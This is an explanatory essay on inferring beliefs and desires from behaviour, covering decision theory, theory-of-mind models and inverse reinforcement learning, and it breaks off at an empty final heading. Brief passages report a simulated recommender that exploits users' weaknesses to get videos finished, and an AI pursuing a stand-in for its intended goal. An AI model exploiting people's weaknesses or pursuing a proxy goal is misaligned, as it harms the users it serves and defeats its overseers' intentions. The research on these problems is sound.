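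An observer could therefore attribute the same beliefs to everyone who obeys Savage's axioms, for example that every state is equally likely, and explain all the differences in their behavior by what they want.

Choices reveal much more about desires. For worried Paul, if the tiger is dangerous, staying is 99 units worse than fleeing and climbing the tree is 4 units worse. For calm Paul, the differences are 891 and 36. The ratio is the same, and both men rank the three acts in the same order. An observer who assumes that Paul maximizes expected utility can therefore learn what he prefers within each state that matters to him, and the relative strength of his preferences within that state. She can't learn how a gain in one state compares with a gain in another, which she needs to work out the probabilities.

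### Imaginary choices

Savage replied that Aumann had described the outcomes wrongly. Mr. Smith receives either $50 with his wife alive or $50 with his wife dead. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and each can have a constant value.

This is a sensible way to describe Mr. Smith's situation, but it creates a problem for the theorem. Savage's method requires preferences between all possible acts, including those that give the same outcome in every state. One such act would give Mr. Smith $50 with his wife alive even if the operation had killed her. Baccelli also objects that Savage's reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition, when we want a method that works for people who have it.

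Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980) develops another method, which supplements real choices with imaginary ones. It gives the example of a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or at home on television. He doesn't know whether it will rain, but he can say in advance what he would do if the forecast gave a 15 percent chance. He might go only if the chance were below 10 percent. Because the question specifies the probability of rain, his answer depends only on how much he would like each outcome.

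For the downhearted husband, the method would go like this:

1. His real bets give the product of probability and utility in each state. An extra dollar is worth 0.5 to him if his wife lives and 0.25 if she dies.
2. The decision theorist then describes lotteries in which his wife has an even chance of living, and asks which he would prefer. He says that an extra $50 if she lives would be as good as an extra $100 if she dies. So money is worth half as much to him if she dies.
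3. Dividing each product by the corresponding utility gives 0.5/1 and 0.25/0.5. Both are 0.5, so he thinks that she is as likely to live as to die.

The method assumes that his real and imaginary preferences agree about what is better within each state. Karni and Schmeidler's *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalizes the result, keeps this assumption.

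It also helps with the devastated husband. He would be indifferent between all sums of money even in an imaginary lottery where his wife was sure to die. From that, the decision theorist could infer that his refusal to bet on her death comes from grief, not from confidence that she will live. But the theorist couldn't calculate how likely he thinks her death is, because that would require dividing zero by zero.

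The method also requires comparing outcomes from different states, which is its most doubtful part. The football fan must say whether he would rather watch in the stadium in the rain or at home in the sun, although nobody could offer him that choice. Mr. Smith must rank $100 with his wife alive against nothing with his wife dead. Baccelli calls these impossible choices. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to imagine situations in which people would make them, but they argue that people do something similar when they change the odds. For example, someone who cancels a flight because of bad weather and goes by land is choosing between two lotteries over how long he will live.

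*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler and colleagues, 1983) gives a related theorem with a weaker requirement. A person's actual preferences must be consistent with those he would have under a single hypothetical set of probabilities, so he only has to say what he would choose if he held certain other beliefs. According to Baccelli, though, later work showed that this isn't enough to determine his actual beliefs uniquely, and that he must compare lotteries with conflicting probabilities.

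Baccelli concludes that choices alone can't reveal people's beliefs about events they have no influence over. His argument relies mainly on the devastated and downhearted husbands, who satisfy every axiom and choose exactly as someone with different beliefs and constant utilities would. Offering the husbands more bets can't reveal their beliefs, because the other person would accept the same bets.

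### Asking the agent

The simplest remedy is to ask Mr. Smith what he thinks of his wife's chances. Economists have usually preferred bets, partly because people act on the beliefs that their bets express, whereas they can say things they wouldn't act on. But bets can be more misleading than answers. Baccelli gives the example of an expert on a foreign election who expects a certain candidate to win, and considers this such a disaster that no prize could console her. Her bets would suggest that she thinks the candidate has no chance, even though she could tell anyone who asked that she expects the candidate to win.

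The decision theorist Robert Nau thinks that we can learn someone's true probabilities only from what he calls "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Mr. Smith might lie to spare his wife's feelings, or be wrong about what he believes. Karni and Schmeidler's method has the same weakness, because a decision theorist using it has to take his word for what he would prefer in an imaginary lottery. Its advantage is that she can check some of his answers against his real bets. If he says that he would want more money if his wife died but turns down every free ticket that pays in that case, something is wrong with either his answer or his bets.

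### Agents who can change the odds

Mr. Smith's beliefs are so hard to discover partly because he can't affect the operation. Drèze and Rustichini, in a survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*, agree that choices don't identify probabilities when the agent has no such influence, but they also consider agents who have it.

An agent's influence over the outcome can also make it harder to infer his beliefs from his bets. Suppose someone offers an archer $100 if he misses a target. If he takes the bet, we can't conclude that he thinks he is a poor shot, because he may be planning to miss. But when an agent can change the odds in enough different ways, the trade-off between probability and utility may no longer hold.

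Suppose worried Paul can throw the tiger some meat, which lowers the chance of danger from 0.9 to 0.5. To match him, calm Paul must keep the same utilities as before, nine times worried Paul's if the tiger is dangerous and one-ninth of them if it is harmless. Without the meat, this works if calm Paul's probabilities are 0.9/9 = 0.1 for danger and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for harmlessness. With the meat, they would have to be 0.5/9 ≈ 0.06 and 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which can't be probabilities because they add up to more than 1. The only utility multipliers that work both with and without the meat are 1 and 1, which leave worried Paul's utilities unchanged.

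This is because Paul now has a choice about which state he is likely to be in. How much he will give up for the meat shows how much better he thinks it is to face a harmless tiger than a dangerous one. Mr. Smith's bets couldn't provide this comparison between states.

In a 2019 article, Baccelli proves a general version of this result and uses it to qualify his earlier conclusion. Instead of maximizing expected utility, a cautious person might judge each act by whichever of several probability estimates makes it look worst. The estimate she uses changes from act to act, much as it does for someone who can change the odds, so her choices alone can sometimes reveal her whole range of estimates.

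These results assume that the agent's utilities don't also vary with the act. Baccelli thinks the problem is hopeless if they do. The results also don't help with ordinary expected utility maximizers like Mr. Smith, who have one set of probabilities and no influence over events. This is awkward, because many philosophers and economists think that everyone should reason about uncertainty that way.

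### Whether the two Pauls think differently

One could argue that worried Paul and calm Paul don't really differ if they always choose alike. Some philosophers take this view of probabilities and utilities in general. Patrick Maher, for instance, described attributing them to someone as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view, several descriptions fit Mr. Smith's bets equally well, and there is no further fact about what he really thinks.

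Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, defends the opposite view, that degrees of belief are real psychological states that help cause preferences. He accepts that different numbers can sometimes represent the same beliefs, just as meters and inches represent the same lengths. We could multiply all of worried Paul's probabilities by ten and still be describing the same beliefs. We could even use a scale on which the numbers for separate events multiply instead of adding, as long as we changed the formula for expected utility to match.

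Elliott therefore needs a test for when two descriptions represent the same psychology. Roughly, one fixed rule must convert the probabilities in one description into those in the other, and a separate fixed rule must convert the utilities, as when we convert meters to inches. Worried Paul and calm Paul fail this test. Fleeing has a utility of −1 for worried Paul whether or not the tiger is dangerous, but for calm Paul it has a utility of −9 in one case and −0.11 in the other. No fixed rule can turn −1 into two different numbers, so Elliott concludes that the two descriptions represent different psychologies, even though they lead to the same preferences.

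Mrs. Smith has a practical reason to agree with him. If her husband is downhearted, his bets fit both a 1/2 chance that the operation will kill her and a 1/3 chance. She might reasonably accept the operation at one of these figures and refuse it at the other, so she will want to know which one he believes. Elliott's test shows that the two differ, but it compares descriptions already written down, and she can't use it to find out which one is true of her husband.

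## The walker who passes a restaurant: how people infer beliefs and desires together

Mr. Smith's friends would probably understand his bets better than the decision theorist would, because they know how much he loves his wife and how grief affects people. People make inferences like this every day, often from a few seconds of behavior, and they usually settle on one or two explanations although many others would fit. To find out how they do this, psychologists have built computer models that infer beliefs and desires from behavior, and compared the models' inferences with people's.

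### A puzzling walk to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed people maps with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. On one map, a walker starts along the shortest path to the cafe but turns off and eats at a donut shop. This is odd even if he wanted a donut all along, because the other branch was closer to where he started. On another map, a walker takes a long route to the cafe instead of a shorter one that passes a donut shop.

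| Kind of explanation | He heads for the cafe but eats a donut | He takes the long way to the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | He likes the farther donut shop better | He enjoys a long walk |
| Ignorance | He didn't know the nearer one was open | He wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed |
| Self-control | He gave in to temptation | He stayed away from the donut shop to avoid temptation |

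In the model, a walker assigns a probability to each place being open and a utility to eating there, and his choices are partly random. He may also be impatient, dividing the utility of a meal by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is his degree of impatience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 1, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the cafe is worth 18. When the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe five, the donut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 to him and the cafe meal 18/6 = 3, so he heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, with the cafe still two steps away, the donut is worth 10 and the cafe meal 6. If he foresees this change of mind, he may take a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If he doesn't, he will stop and eat a donut.

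To explain a route, the model compares many possible walkers, each with a different combination of beliefs, utilities and impatience. It uses Bayes's theorem:

probability of a walker, given the route ∝ probability of the route, given that walker × prior probability of that walker

The priors are uniform, so every value within set limits starts out equally likely. The model infers beliefs and desires together, so a conclusion about one affects the other. The second walker's route is evidence that he likes noodles a lot if he was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if he thought the shop was closed.

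In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew which places were open, and saw earlier walks suggesting that he preferred the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. His beliefs and main preference were already settled, so few other things could explain his route.

The second experiment left both open. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the first walk and 40 to explain the second, in their own words. One wrote that the first walker "did not know there was a closer location". The researchers sorted the answers by whether they mentioned ignorance of the nearer donut shop, a false belief about the noodle shop, a preference for the farther donut shop, or self-control. For both walks, the model's top three explanations were also the participants' top three, though this is a modest test because there were only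 four to rank.

Both the model and the participants favored explanations based on false beliefs and preferences over those based on self-control. The model does so because temptation explains the first walk only if the walker's utilities fall within a narrow range. In the example above, the cafe has to be worth more than 15, or he wouldn't set out for it, and less than 30, or he wouldn't stop for a donut. Ignorance of the nearer donut shop explains the walk without this restriction. The model favors an explanation that works for many values over one that works for only a few, even if neither is strange in itself.

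In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the participants thought he did. The margin of error was seven points, so this doesn't show that most people would think he preferred the cafe. But if the participants had only counted choices, nearly all would have said he preferred donuts.

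The model can identify a lapse of self-control because it allows for only a few kinds of irrationality. Later work showed that inferring a walker's beliefs and desires becomes far harder if the walker might be irrational in any way.

### The missing food truck

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar task. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. There are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck.

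People who watched this concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. So they attributed to him a false belief and a desire for something that was not in the scene. The table shows why the alternatives explain his behavior less well.

| What he wants most | What he expects behind the building | What he would do |
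|---|---|---|
| Korean food | Any truck, or none | Go straight to the Korean truck |
| Lebanese food | The Lebanese truck | Walk around the building and eat there |
| Mexican food | Nothing | Go straight to the Korean truck |
| Mexican food | The Mexican truck | Walk around, find the Lebanese truck, and go back if he likes Korean food better |

Only the last student would take the whole path. Walking past the Korean truck suggests that he hopes for something better, and turning back suggests that he didn't find it at the Lebanese truck.

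The model assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and plans an efficient route to the food he wants, with a small penalty for each step. It starts by treating his possible desires and initial beliefs as roughly equally likely. Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The researchers then correlated these ratings with the predictions of the full model, two versions with a part removed, and a rule that used only cues from his movement, such as which truck he walked toward. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

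| Model | Correlation with people's ratings of desires | Correlation with people's ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that can't represent false beliefs is also worse at inferring desires, since it can't explain why someone would walk toward a truck that isn't there. Movement cues predicted the belief ratings almost as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are not strong evidence that people reason about plans. The evidence for the full model is that it did well on both beliefs and desires.

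In a second experiment, 176 people learned the agent's order of preference for three food carts and had to work out from his path where the carts were. The correlation was again 0.91. As with Law's thirsty man, the observers already knew what the agent wanted.

These correlations measure how well the model predicts what observers conclude, but not whether the observers were right, because the student was fictional. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may judge accurately when someone is simply walking toward food, but may expect too much rationality in other settings. They also left out five scenarios in which no rational student would have taken the path shown.

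### Why nobody thinks Paul wants to be eaten

An observer who makes the same assumptions about Paul can dismiss most of Plantinga's stories. If Paul has a clear view of the tiger, he should believe it is a tiger, which counts against the illusion and the starting signal. If he has learned from experience how to get close to animals, he shouldn't think that running away is the way to pet one.

The Paul who wants a tiger to eat him is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because he plans sensibly, but his desire is very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million wants a tiger to eat him, and that one in ten of those would doubt that this tiger will do it. Suppose nine people in ten want to live and would expect the tiger to kill them. Before Paul moves, the ordinary explanation is then about nine million times as probable as the odd one. Both explanations predict that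 he will run, so the ratio stays the same when he does. The observer prefers the ordinary explanation only because of what she already knew about people.

In the food-truck task, the inference seems to depend mostly on the path, since the priors are roughly uniform. But the researchers had already excluded many possibilities by leaving them off the list. A student who wanted Korean food and believed that the truck serves only people who have first walked around the building would take the same path. This belief is much like the belief that running away is how to pet a tiger, and the model in effect gives it a prior of zero.

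Two of the food-truck researchers have since raised a related problem. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out that every such model describes one kind of agent doing one task, whereas people can reason about almost any social situation. They propose that people share something more like a programming language, with terms such as "knows" and "wants", in which they can write a new model for each situation. This could explain how people construct explanations, but they could also write Plantinga's stories in such a language, so they must still have some sense of which explanations are worth considering.

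*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gets that sense from a language model, which proposes possible beliefs and goals and estimates how likely each is. On five sets of questions about people's mental states, the method averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 63 percent for the same language model alone and 83 percent when people specified the structure of each model by hand. In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey later damages them without her knowing, and she then starts arranging them for a customer's anniversary. The program's first model leaves out her action and her goal, and gives an even chance that she thinks the roses are fresh. To improve the estimate, the program adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. The goal matters because if she had a grudge against the customer, she might use the roses knowing that they were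 damaged.

The assumption about what an agent can see has also been supported in more realistic scenes. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *POPKI*, showed 84 people animations of an agent that repeatedly approached one of two objects and later chose the other. People were surprised if the agent had been able to see both objects from the start. They were much less surprised if a barrier had hidden the second object, because the agent's earlier choices were then weak evidence of what it preferred. The predictions of a model that tracks what the agent has seen correlated with people's ratings at 0.85. If the agent had seen both objects before a barrier hid one, people were about 20 percent less surprised than if it could see both throughout. The model didn't reproduce this difference, perhaps because it doesn't account for forgetting.

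### When both explanations are ordinary

Priors help much less when every explanation is ordinary. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that proposers care about fairness. But a selfish proposer may offer half because he expects the other player to refuse anything less.

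Manski works out the best offer for six types of proposer. Some want only to maximize their own payoff, and others care equally about both players' payoffs. The offers below are for a sum of $100.

| How the proposer thinks the chance of acceptance changes | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| It rises from 1/2 to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $50 | $25 | $50 |
| It rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $50 | $50 | $50 |
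| It rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six offer half. None of them has a desire as rare as the wish to be eaten, and none values the same outcome differently in different states, as Mr. Smith does.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski finds this assumption implausible. Young people deciding whether to go to college would need to know how much it will raise their earnings, and labor economists who study that question disagree about the answer. A wrong assumption can also lead to wrong conclusions about what people want. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate what college is worth, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

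Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities in surveys and combine the answers with data on their choices. Since the early 1990s, for example, economists have asked people how likely they are to lose their jobs and what they expect to earn. This is better than assuming what people believe, though it depends on them reporting their beliefs accurately, which Manski mostly takes for granted. He also suggests letting people give a range of probabilities, since someone with no exact figure in mind will otherwise have to make one up.

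### Judging others by ourselves

People base many of their priors about others on themselves. In *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, people started from their own attitudes when guessing someone else's attitudes to effort, delay and risk. They revised these guesses as they watched the other person choose, and eventually predicted about 85 percent of the choices correctly. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* reviews earlier evidence that people overestimate how much others share their preferences. But children understand by about 18 months that other people may like different things, according to research summarized in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*.

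People can guess what other humans believe and want fairly well by starting from their own beliefs and desires, because humans have similar bodies and needs and mostly learn about the world in similar ways. This would work less well with Plantinga's tribe, because a visitor would wrongly assume that its members think of apples as he does.

Language models may differ from us in how their choices relate to their beliefs. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) describes tests in which models filled in a table of beliefs and, separately, made a choice for which those beliefs mattered. A Gemini model chose correctly in 188 cases and a GPT model in 183. Gemini's table was entirely correct in 177 of its 188 cases, but GPT's was in only 113 of its 183. A choice may depend on a single entry in the table, so a model can choose correctly while getting other entries wrong.

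In another 26 cases, Gemini filled in the whole table correctly and still made the wrong choice. If the table accurately records what Gemini believed, an observer who assumed that it chose sensibly would have wrongly attributed the choice to a false belief.

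## The planner and the reward: when observing every choice is not enough

An observer who can't assume that an agent chooses sensibly has to work out how it chooses, as well as what it believes and wants. Machine-learning researchers face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function that scores what a system does, and the system learns by trial and error to earn a high total. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but a score for driving well is much harder to write down. So researchers record people driving, infer a reward function that would explain what they did, and use that function to train a system.

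Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, though economists had been doing something similar since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to infer how travelers weigh time, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

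Both fields usually assume that people are rational, apart from some randomness. Even then, different rewards can explain the same behavior. Suppose one cat goes through the left of two doors because its food is there, and another cat doesn't care about the food but likes going through the left door. As long as the food stays where it is, they behave alike. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no amount of data from a single environment removes this kind of ambiguity.

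Moving the food to the right-hand door would show which cat wants the food and which likes the left door. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing a rational agent in two environments is enough to recover its rewards, up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. But a third cat that wants the food might still go left because it hasn't learned that the food has moved. It would behave like the cat that likes the left door, so the experiment works only if we assume that the cat knows where the food is.

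### Splitting a policy in three ways

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how rational an agent is. They describe the agent with three terms. Its policy, π, specifies what it does in every situation it may meet. Its reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. Its planner, *p*, is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, so that:

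*p*(*R*) = π

The planner includes everything that comes between wanting and acting, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. If Paul runs away from the tiger because he wants to pet it and believes that running away is the way to do so, his wish belongs to his reward function and his belief belongs to his planner.

Suppose that each morning Maria can only take her umbrella or leave it at home. She takes it when the sky is overcast and leaves it when the sky is clear. Here are three pairs of planner and reward function that produce this policy.

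| Planner | Taking it, overcast | Leaving it, overcast | Taking it, clear | Leaving it, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Takes it when overcast and leaves it when clear, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, Maria is rational and gets what she wants. In the second, she has the opposite desires and is anti-rational, so she always does what she likes least. In the third, she has no preferences and takes the umbrella by reflex.

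The second Maria, who is anti-rational, resembles Law's hominid B, who reasoned backward. But B reversed every connection, so his mistakes didn't always cancel out. Maria reverses only the last step. She correctly works out what each action will bring and then picks the worst, so she behaves exactly like the rational Maria however long the reasoning is.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same thing can be done with any behavior and any desires:

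For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

The one-line proof is to let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so that every reward function is compatible with π. This is called a no-free-lunch result, after the theorems showing that no method of learning works without assumptions. Maria's behavior therefore doesn't rule out any reward function, even one that gives her a point each time she takes an umbrella out into the sun.

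### What a wrong choice could cost

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on Maria's behalf. Regret is how much less reward a course of action earns than the best possible one would have earned. Suppose a helper packs Maria's bag without knowing what she wants, and she scores −1 for having the umbrella and 1 for not having it. If he always packs it, his regret is 2 every morning, the largest possible. If he tosses a coin, her average score is 0 and his regret is 1, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case regret.

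Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this from Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy a helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Since behavior alone excludes no reward function, watching Maria first doesn't improve this worst case.

A more ordinary mistake is to treat people's weaknesses as things they want. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Users were more likely to finish a video if it matched their preferences or if it exploited weaknesses such as susceptibility to cliff-hangers. A system that knew everything about them and tried to get videos finished succeeded 77 percent of the time, but its users scored about −2.4, where 0 is the value of doing something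 else. A system that always chose the video they would like best got only 46 percent finished, but its users scored about 3. An observer who assumed that people finish the videos they want to see would prefer the first system. The numbers depend on how Gorman and Armstrong set up the simulation, but they show how the error arises.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Nobody seriously thinks that Maria wants to get wet and always fails. That explanation seems contrived, and scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's second main result is that this preference doesn't single out the true split. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

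1. Any planner and reward function together yield the policy, and it takes very little code to apply one to the other. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. Anyone can write the three pairs in the table by adding a few lines to that program. For the first reward function, for example, the extra lines run the policy and award a point to whichever action it picks. So these pairs are about as short as a pair can be.
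3. Two minus signs, one in the planner and one before the reward function, turn any pair into its opposite. So the true account of what someone wants is about as long as an account in which she wants the reverse.
4. An account that people would find reasonable must also specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how serious they are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the reasonable account is probably longer.

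Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for someone's policy has 10,000 lines. The pairs in the table might then need 10,010 lines, the reasonable account 12,000 and its reverse 12,002. A preference for short programs would favor the table's pairs and hardly distinguish the reasonable account from its reverse.

The first three steps are solid, provided that the programming language can express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Someone could invent a language that expresses the reasonable account in a single character, but only by building that account into the language. The fourth step is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that our judgments of rationality are complicated and variable. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed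 how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to include such details. Psychologists have also found that Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument, so an account of someone's mistakes depends partly on who wrote it.

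This step is less convincing for some machines. The shortest program that exactly reproduces a given chess engine's play may well consist of a search procedure and a function that scores positions. The reasonable account would then be about as short as any other, but simplicity still wouldn't favor it over its reverse, or over the claim that the whole program is one reflex.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Considering only the simplicity of the reward function favors the third row of the table, whose rewards are all zero, and considering only the simplicity of the planner favors the first two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all three rows, but a combination that uses one row's method in some situations and another's in the rest can still meet the requirement.

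### Why more observation doesn't help

Most of the odd explanations of Paul's escape fail once his situation changes. Because the decision theorist knows that Mr. Smith maximizes expected utility, the decision theorist can infer some of his preferences from his bets, but not his beliefs.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer much more evidence but don't assume the agent is rational. The observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching can't reveal anything new. If Maria moves to a desert or breaks her arm, her policy already covers what she will do, and so does each of the three planners. The observer still can't even tell whether she wants something or its opposite.

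Asking Maria what she wants doesn't help by itself either, because her answer is also part of her policy. If she says she wants to stay dry, the rational Maria is telling the truth. The anti-rational Maria wants to get wet and would like people to know it, but she acts against her desires, so she says the same thing. To learn anything from her answer, we need to assume something about how her words relate to her wishes.

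### What can be recovered under stated assumptions

An observer who assumes enough about either an agent's beliefs or its rewards can recover the other. If an agent has two options in each of ten situations, its behavior gives the observer ten numbers, the probabilities that it picks the first option in each situation. Rawat and Rust count 211 numbers in a full description of the agent's rewards, patience and beliefs about what its actions lead to. Economists usually supply the missing information by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which Manski found implausible. The tennis researchers whom Rawat and Rust cite instead assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They inferred what servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained their poor choices. This is convincing because it is safe to assume that a professional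 wants to win.

Researchers often allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose at random but pick better options more often. In a common version of this model, the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a man who wants to stop smoking lights a cigarette on nine evenings out of ten. Under this model, smoking is worth log 9, or about 2.2 units, more to him than not smoking. Watching him for another year would only make an observer more confident in this estimate, because his mistake isn't random.

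Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how wrong such a model can be before it leads to wrong conclusions. They distinguish partial identifiability, where several reward functions would produce the same behavior even if the model is right, from misspecification, where people don't choose the way the model assumes. For example, most models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but many people discount it more like the walker who gives in at the door of the donut shop.

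Skalse and Abate analyze three standard models. In one the agent always chooses optimally, in another it chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and in the third it seeks reward while keeping its choices as random as it can. For each, they work out exactly which reward functions an observer can't tell apart. They also give necessary and sufficient conditions for how far real behavior may depart from the model before the inferred reward is wrong. These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because Skalse and Abate start from a particular planner and ask how inaccurate it can be, instead of inferring the planner and the reward together. The conditions help someone who already has a fairly good model of how people choose. But Skalse and Abate don't show that any particular person meets them, and they doubt that anyone will ever build a fully accurate model.

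In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer knows what an AI system wants, and that the system chooses optimally and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment. Even so, the observer may be unable to tell how the system would act elsewhere. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The table gives the success rates the AI would expect under two possible world models (internal accounts of how the disease works), derived from the equations in the example.

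| World model | Treatment A, usual patients | Treatment B, usual patients | Treatment A, blood pressure fixed by a second drug | Treatment B, blood pressure fixed by a second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

With either model, the AI gives its usual patients treatment B and correctly predicts the results. For patients on the second drug, it chooses B under the first model and A under the second. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities, and Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out a choice. But they also consider an AI that pursues a stand-in for the intended goal. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to that goal, the AI's past behavior doesn't limit what it might prefer in the new environment.

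### Attributing a goal and a world together

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical version in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They attribute a goal and a believed environment together, as a "teleo-environment", whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the environment as known. A teleo-environment is an imagined world, not necessarily like the real one, that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal the system can't see. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to the system if the system's behavior gives the best possible chance of at least one success in that world.

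Every system's behavior is optimal for some goal and set of beliefs. If nothing a system does affects its chance of success, any behavior is optimal, even a stone's. And if a system's behavior involves no randomness, there is always an imagined world in which that behavior is the only optimal one. For example, Maria might believe that departing from her umbrella routine even once would permanently end her chance of success. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means that finding a goal and beliefs that fit a system's behavior is no evidence that the system is an agent. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any desire fits any behavior if the planner can be as irrational as we like, whereas here the agent is always rational and only its beliefs can be arbitrarily strange.

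Another of their examples shows how different combinations of belief and goal can lead even a sensible agent to the same choice. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. There is a 90 percent chance that its first attempt worked and it is now in world X, where action A would bring a second success. There is a 10 percent chance that it failed and is in world Y, where only action B brings success. The agent can't tell which world it is in. It should choose B, because if it has already succeeded, its choice makes no difference to its goal. An agent that was certain of being in Y would also choose B, so an observer could easily mistake the first agent's 10 percent belief in Y for certainty.

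McGregor and colleagues don't yet have a way to rank the attributions that fit. They suspect that the limits of real agents, such as limited memory, will provide one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that whether a system is goal-directed depends only on how well a formal model fits it, and is not an objective property of the system. The no-go theorem doesn't establish this, because it concerns only behavior, and two systems that behave alike may work differently inside.

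### Assumptions that almost everyone shares

People understand each other fairly well despite these theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

Many of these assumptions are easy to accept. Gorman and Armstrong's example is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad. We can just as easily assume that people don't systematically do the opposite of what they want, which rules out the second row of Maria's table, or that they usually act for reasons, which rules out the third.

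The first row is harder to exclude because it treats everything a person does as what she wants. That may be right for Maria's umbrella, but for the man who smokes on nine evenings out of ten, it is the mistake we are trying to avoid. To correct it, an observer has to assume something about which actions are lapses, and people agree less about that. Gorman and Armstrong think other assumptions would have to settle conflicts within a single person, for instance by giving moral values priority over tastes. They think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand, and expect programmers to try some assumptions, see what the system learns, and revise them. So the simple assumptions are enough to tell whether someone wants to stay dry, but not to settle every case of temptation or bias. They are also about humans, so we have less reason to apply them to a machine.

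### Looking inside the agent

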